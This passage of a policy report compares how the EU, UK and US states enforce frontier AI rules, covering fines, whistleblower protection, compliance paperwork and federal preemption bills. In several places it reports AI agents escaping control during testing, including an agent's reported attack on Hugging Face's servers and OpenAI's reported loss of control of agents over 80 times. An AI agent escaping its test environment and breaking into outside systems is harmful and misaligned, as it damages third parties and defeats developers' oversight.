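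In November, three research and advocacy groups wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk reports, they wanted the Commission to follow up its requests with the full range of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what developers declare about their compute and test results. Such checks would be useful because, without an independent estimate, the AI Office might never notice if a developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.1 × 10^25 and so avoided the presumption of systemic risk.

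Commissioner Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps.

The criticism of the AI Office's staffing is stronger than that of its pace. Christoph suggests comparing the Office with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first formal proceeding, against X, that December. If the AI Office opens a case against OpenAI or Anthropic this winter, it will have moved about as fast.

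However, the Commission didn't fine X until December 2025, when it imposed €120 million. On the same timetable, an AI case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the beginning of 2029, when the models involved would be long out of date. To deal with a dangerous model while people are still using it, the AI Office will have to rely on its power to demand measures.

### Who enforces the state laws

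In California, New York and Illinois, the Attorney General enforces the state's frontier AI law by asking a court for civil penalties. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation for large developers, depending on severity, but the law itself sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers that neglect their duties. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

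These limits depend on what counts as one violation, which SB 53 doesn't define. Suppose the company releases Model A even though its safeguards failed the test in its framework, then claims in its transparency report that it followed the framework. The Attorney General could treat the release as one violation and the false statement as another, for a maximum of $2 million. The state could also argue that each day on sale was a new violation, bringing the total to hundreds of millions of dollars within a year, but a court might well reject that.

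Private parties can't enforce these duties. Only California's Attorney General can recover penalties under SB 53, and New York's law doesn't let private parties sue over a breach either. If Model A's developer never published a framework, a hospital could complain to the state but couldn't sue the developer over it. The hospital could still sue for negligence if the model damaged its systems.

In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under a much older California statute, the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders because private plaintiffs can't collect penalties under that law. The groups also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies'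 conduct. California's Supreme Court made that easier for advocacy groups in 2023, when it accepted that staff time spent responding to a harmful practice can count as such a loss.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta used the same general law when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a statute on public nuisances, which are activities that endanger a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of any other law, so the state could still add SB 53 to the case, but the suit doesn't depend on it.

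There are good reasons to sue under the older laws instead of SB 53. State officials had already said that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, which would have weakened a claim based on the missing report. The older laws also allow remedies beyond penalties, which are all that SB 53 provides. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

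The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. But courts may count each misleading leaflet or advertisement as a separate violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. OpenAI has made its safety claims to a very large audience, so penalties under this older law could far exceed those under SB 53.

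The state mainly alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls on its tests while knowing they were inadequate. It says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its internal policies. If any of those policies were in its published safety framework, ignoring them could also have violated SB 53.

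OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General. The court has not yet decided the case.

Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and served the subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state sued less than seven weeks later. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI replied mostly with public information and redacted messages. Suing gives the state more ways to get documents and question employees under oath, which may be one reason it didn't wait for better answers.

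States without a frontier AI law can also pressure developers. Pennsylvania has no equivalent of SB 53, but its Attorney General joined a group of 15 states that demanded explanations from OpenAI after the attack (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

### What British regulators could do

British regulators can impose larger fines than the AI Act allows, but for different offences. The data protection regulator can fine a company up to 4% of worldwide turnover, or $400 million for Model A's developer. It could act if the company leaked customers' conversations or trained on personal data unlawfully. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a company up to 10% of turnover, or $1 billion for the same developer, for misleading consumers. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can also fine up to 10% under the Online Safety Act, which covers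 illegal content on some chatbots.

Of these, the CMA comes closest to policing safety claims. Suppose the company tells British consumers in its advertising that no known method gets past Model A's filter more than 3% of the time, although AISI has told it about one that works 8% of the time. The CMA could treat this as misleading advertising. If the company said nothing about its safeguards, the CMA would have little basis for acting.

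The police could investigate if an agent broke into a British computer. But the main hacking offence requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and that intent would be hard to prove against engineers whose agent had escaped from a test.

### How breaches come to light

Authorities rarely detect breaches themselves, so they depend on others to report them. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers. According to California's complaint, OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. The Midas Project built its case about GPT-5.3-Codex by comparing two documents OpenAI had published. Neither method would reveal a breach that harms no outsider and appears in no public document, such as when a company skips a test it promised to run.

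The AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler. The AI Act gives those companies the right to lodge a complaint, and they may be the first to notice if a developer's documentation is wrong. But only the developer's own staff are likely to know about a skipped test, and they may lose their jobs if they report it.

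| | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in some cases |
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people inside the company |
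| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
| UK, general employment law | Employees, agency staff and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety | The employer or a designated regulator; others under stricter conditions |

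The EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. Illinois's whistleblower rules start in January. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

California's SB 53 protects few whistleblowers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed it with late amendments. Suppose an engineer who builds billing software for Model A's developer sees that the risk officer signed the release form before the safeguard tests had finished. Her job has nothing to do with safety incidents, so SB 53 doesn't protect her. California's general whistleblower law probably does, because it is illegal for the company to break its own framework and she would be reporting a suspected breach. But if the framework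 was so vague that the company hadn't broken it, she could be reporting a real danger without clear protection under either law.

An engineer in the company's Dublin office would be better protected. Whatever her job, EU law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had broken the AI Act. She could report it to the AI Office without first telling her manager.

A whistleblower in London could rely on a breach of Californian or EU law, since British whistleblower law also covers breaches of foreign legal duties. AISI has the expertise to understand her report, but it isn't a regulator, so to be protected when reporting to it, she would probably have to meet the stricter conditions that apply to people who go to the press. Ministers could easily fix this by adding AISI to the official list of bodies that workers can safely approach.

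### Would a fine change the decision to release?

The EU can fine Model A's developer up to 3% of its $10 billion annual revenue, which is $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. California can fine it up to $1 million for one violation, or about 53 minutes' revenue. In New York, the developer would have to commit 101 violations for the maximum fines to reach the EU figure.

Suppose the company could fix Model A's filter by delaying the launch for a month, at a cost of $100 million in lost sales. Two violations in California would cost at most $2 million, so if the company cared only about money, it would release the model without the fix even if it was certain to be fined. The maximum EU fine would justify the delay only if the company thought it had more than a one in three chance of receiving it. A $50 million fine would not justify the delay even if it was certain. A fine would also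 deter the company less if it arrived two years later.

Taking the model off the market is a stronger threat than a fine. If Model A earned $1 billion a year in the EU, the revenue lost from a withdrawal would exceed the maximum fine in less than four months, and some customers would never come back. But thousands of European businesses might depend on the model, so the Commission would hesitate to withdraw it. It could more easily restrict one dangerous ability, such as long hacking tasks, and leave the rest on sale. For a developer, that is probably a more serious prospect than a full recall.

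Bad publicity can change a company's behaviour before any authority imposes a penalty. Within four months of disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had faced questions from the EU and 15 states, and a lawsuit from California. Nobody had fined it by then, but it had already published outside reports and tightened its safeguards. It may have taken these steps to repair its reputation, to prepare for court or because its staff were alarmed, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

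Publicity is an uneven punishment. Hugging Face is well known in the industry and spoke openly about the attack, which drew attention to it. Most of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California drew no such attention because the public didn't know about them. A company that expects a breach to stay secret has little reason to fear for its reputation, and a small fine won't make up for that missing deterrent.

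## Meeting several sets of rules at once

The company behind Model A has to satisfy the AI Office and three states, and it may also send material to CAISI and AISI. It can do most of the work once, because they all want to know about the same model and tests, but the form, reader and deadline differ.

### Which documents can the company reuse?

| Document for Model A | Among the three states | Between the states and the EU |
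|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reuse unchanged, if the company writes it in the detail New York requires | Reuse with additions, such as measurable risk tiers and a part on harmful manipulation |
| Report at release | Reuse unchanged, if the risk summaries are machine-readable for Illinois | Make separately, because the AI Office needs the much longer model report |
| Training summary | Only California requires one | Make separately, from the same inventory of datasets |
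| Incident report | Reuse with additions, such as whether the incident involved internal use | Reuse with additions, including the harm, the chain of events and later a root cause analysis |
| Audit report | Only Illinois requires one, from 2028 | Reuse as supporting evidence; outside evaluators must still test the model separately |
| Summary of internal-use risks | Reuse unchanged | No EU equivalent |

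CAISI and AISI don't prescribe any of these documents, so the company can simply offer them the model report.

The company should write the model report first and draw the public state report from it. This saves time and prevents contradictions between the two, which California's Attorney General could use as evidence of a misleading statement.

Reusing the framework carries a legal risk, because a promise written to satisfy the AI Office becomes enforceable in California once the company publishes it as part of its state framework. Lawyers may prefer a common core with a separate EU annex, though the company then has to keep the two consistent.

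The shortest incident-reporting deadline determines when a company's first report is due. In the April 2027 example, the company could send its Illinois report to New York and California on the same day, with the item on internal use added, and then expand it for the AI Office two days later.

### When one government accepts another's paperwork

SB 53 gives developers a way to avoid duplicate incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it intends to follow the designated federal rule, and does follow it, is treated as complying with the state's reporting rules, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. A developer that declares this intent and then breaks the federal rule also violates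 SB 53.

The clause has little use yet because no federal law clearly requires these reports. But federal guidance would also qualify, so CAISI could publish a reporting standard without waiting for Congress, and California could accept it.

New York and Illinois share California's definition of an incident, so a federal rule that met California's requirements should also meet theirs. But California's designation of that rule would have no effect in either state, so a company would have to keep reporting to each state until that state accepted the federal rule under its own law.

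The EU doesn't treat compliance with American law as compliance with the AI Act. The Act allows agreements under which foreign bodies can assess products for the EU market, but only for high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could submit its Californian framework as evidence, and the Commission would judge it on its merits. Any developer can cite the Code in the part of its state framework on international standards, but following the Code doesn't excuse it from any state duty.

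### What compliance costs

Estimates of the work needed to comply are scarce and rough. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several language models to estimate how much work an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would create. The estimates ranged from about 1,000 to 2,800 hours in the first year. At $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $560,000, which Model A's developer takes in as revenue in about half an hour.

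These estimates are weak evidence because they are language models' guesses about a bill that later changed. They also leave out the costs of testing and of delaying a launch. Still, the paperwork would have to cost almost 180 times the highest estimate to reach 1% of this company's revenue.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, foreign and company rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, says a federal law could reduce the compliance burden on American companies. The saving would probably be small for Model A, because the most expensive work, such as 20 days of evaluations with outside testers, comes mainly from the EU's Code, which Congress can't change.

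### Do three state laws make a national standard?

*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the three state laws "a de facto national framework" and advises developers to build a single compliance programme for all of them. The laws cover any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, which in practice means every major developer.

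OpenAI has said much the same. It endorsed the Illinois bill and, on the day the state's House passed it, released a governance framework designed to match all three states' requirements.

The lawyers are right about published documents. A hospital in Ohio can read the transparency report that California requires for Model A, and the company has no reason to write a worse one for Ohio. But incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential and go only to the three states. Ohio's officials receive neither, and they can't seek a penalty if the company violates its framework.

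The common standard is also fragile. Officials can interpret the same words differently. California decided that the Hugging Face attack didn't have to be reported, but that decision wouldn't bind New York in a similar case next year. Legislatures can also change their own states' rules. California's AB 1, with its lower compute threshold and state-assigned evaluators, would mean the state's rules no longer matched those of the other two states. Newsweek describes another new Californian bill, SB 27, which would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and serving customers. It would also let the state limit the computing power they use for frontier research.

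### The attempts to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, without passing a federal law to replace the state ones. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a larger bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

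President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state ones. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubts that such a standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress had clearly given the commission that power.

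An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the task force needs a constitutional argument or an existing federal statute. It could argue that California burdens commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law that sets standards for how out-of-state farmers keep pigs if the meat is sold in California. A free-speech argument looks more promising, and the Ninth Circuit is already considering one in xAI's case against the training data law. The task force does not appear to have sued over any of the three frontier laws, and SB 53 was still in force a year after the order.

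In its March 2026 National Policy Framework, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard, while leaving the states some powers, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

### The Great American AI Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to report on their models and undergo third-party audits, with civil penalties for breaches and protection for whistleblowers (Samp, Tobey and colleagues, *US Federal*, 2026). Large developers would have had to hire federally licensed verification bodies. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute (DLA Piper, *Unpacking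 the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would displace California's training data law and turn the state frontier rules into federal ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) said the Illinois law would survive, while DLA Piper thought all three frontier laws could be preempted.

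Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that Congress should not pass the draft as written. He thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier-model part of the draft into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and an introduction date of 23 July. The bill uses the states' 10^26 threshold but sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

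| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or started to | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, federal registration |
| Very large | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verification body |

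The spending test would cover a laboratory that had raised billions but sold little, which the states' revenue test could miss. Model A's developer, with $10 billion in annual revenue, would be in the top tier if it had spent $10 billion on AI development over three years. The bill would not cover Model B, and the state laws don't cover it either.

Several of the bill's duties go further than current state law. The verification body would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it, whereas an Illinois auditor only has to check compliance. If the verification body found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that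 ignored the order could face a penalty of $10 million a day, and people who broke it wilfully could go to prison.

The bill would also close the gap in incident reporting that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) classifies loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, so one report would reach many governments.

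The bill's compute threshold is a weakness because it would leave out some leading models, as the state laws do. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the threshold, which could leave out more models, but could not lower it.

#### What would happen to state law

The preemption clause covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses use AI, and protect children. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it could probably continue. The training data law would probably stay in force too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk.

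The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they applied before Congress acted. The sponsors plainly intend the clause to cover them anyway. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. However, a court would start with the bill's wording, which does not include the summary.

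The new clause is narrower than the June draft's, but it has no end date. It would also take effect without delay, while developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. As drafted, the states could lose the power to enforce their framework rules up to a year before the federal rules applied.

The bill drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls this odd because employees could lose their jobs for using the bill's confidential reporting channel. State whistleblower rules might fill part of the gap, since they are not among the three preempted subjects.

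### After the November elections

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Executive order of December 2025 | Directs federal agencies but overrides no state law |
| White House framework of March 2026 | A recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act | Still a discussion draft, never introduced |
| FRONTIER Act | Sent to two House committees in July; lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 |

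Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The new Congress would have to start over with a new bill.

President Trump could veto a federal AI bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as a chance for light regulation that both sides could accept. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to outlast the elections but thinks the elections could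 bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Congress is very unlikely to pass a law by 1 March 2027, so the company should keep its plans for Model A and prepare its state documents as if no federal bill existed.

### The case for one national rule

Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). Trahan also wants to prevent a patchwork of state rules. OpenAI has proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into a federal one (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

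The patchwork argument is not very strong for current laws, because one set of documents nearly meets the requirements of all three states. It is stronger for possible future laws. If California required state-assigned evaluators and Massachusetts required evaluators chosen by the developer, the company might have to pay two teams to test Model A for the same risks.

A better argument for federal law is that the federal government has classified expertise and can restrict a model nationwide. An order from Illinois would leave Model A on sale in every other state.

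### The case for keeping the state laws

A federal law could set a minimum and let states go further. Critics of the June draft objected that it would instead replace a state floor with a federal ceiling, the Washington Examiner reported. Congress rarely revises technical laws quickly, whereas Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year after California passed a law without them. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others treats California's experience as evidence that federal lawmakers can use. They would have less of that evidence if states stopped experimenting.

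Opponents also worry that a purely federal law might do very little if a president didn't want to penalise American AI companies. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. But the Under Secretary would write the minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verification bodies, so a reluctant administration could still weaken the rules the states enforce.

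The narrower clause persuaded some critics to support the bill. According to Capitol Releases, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June draft because it would have barred states from setting even light rules on transparency and testing, but later endorsed the FRONTIER Act. Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but still wanted some flaws fixed.

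On balance, the FRONTIER Act would give the public more protection than the three state laws do now, if the federal government enforced it. Congress could reduce the risk by keeping the state laws in force until the federal duties begin, and by letting them take effect again if the Commerce Department misses its deadlines for writing the rules. Developers would lose little in the meantime, because they already have to comply with the state laws.
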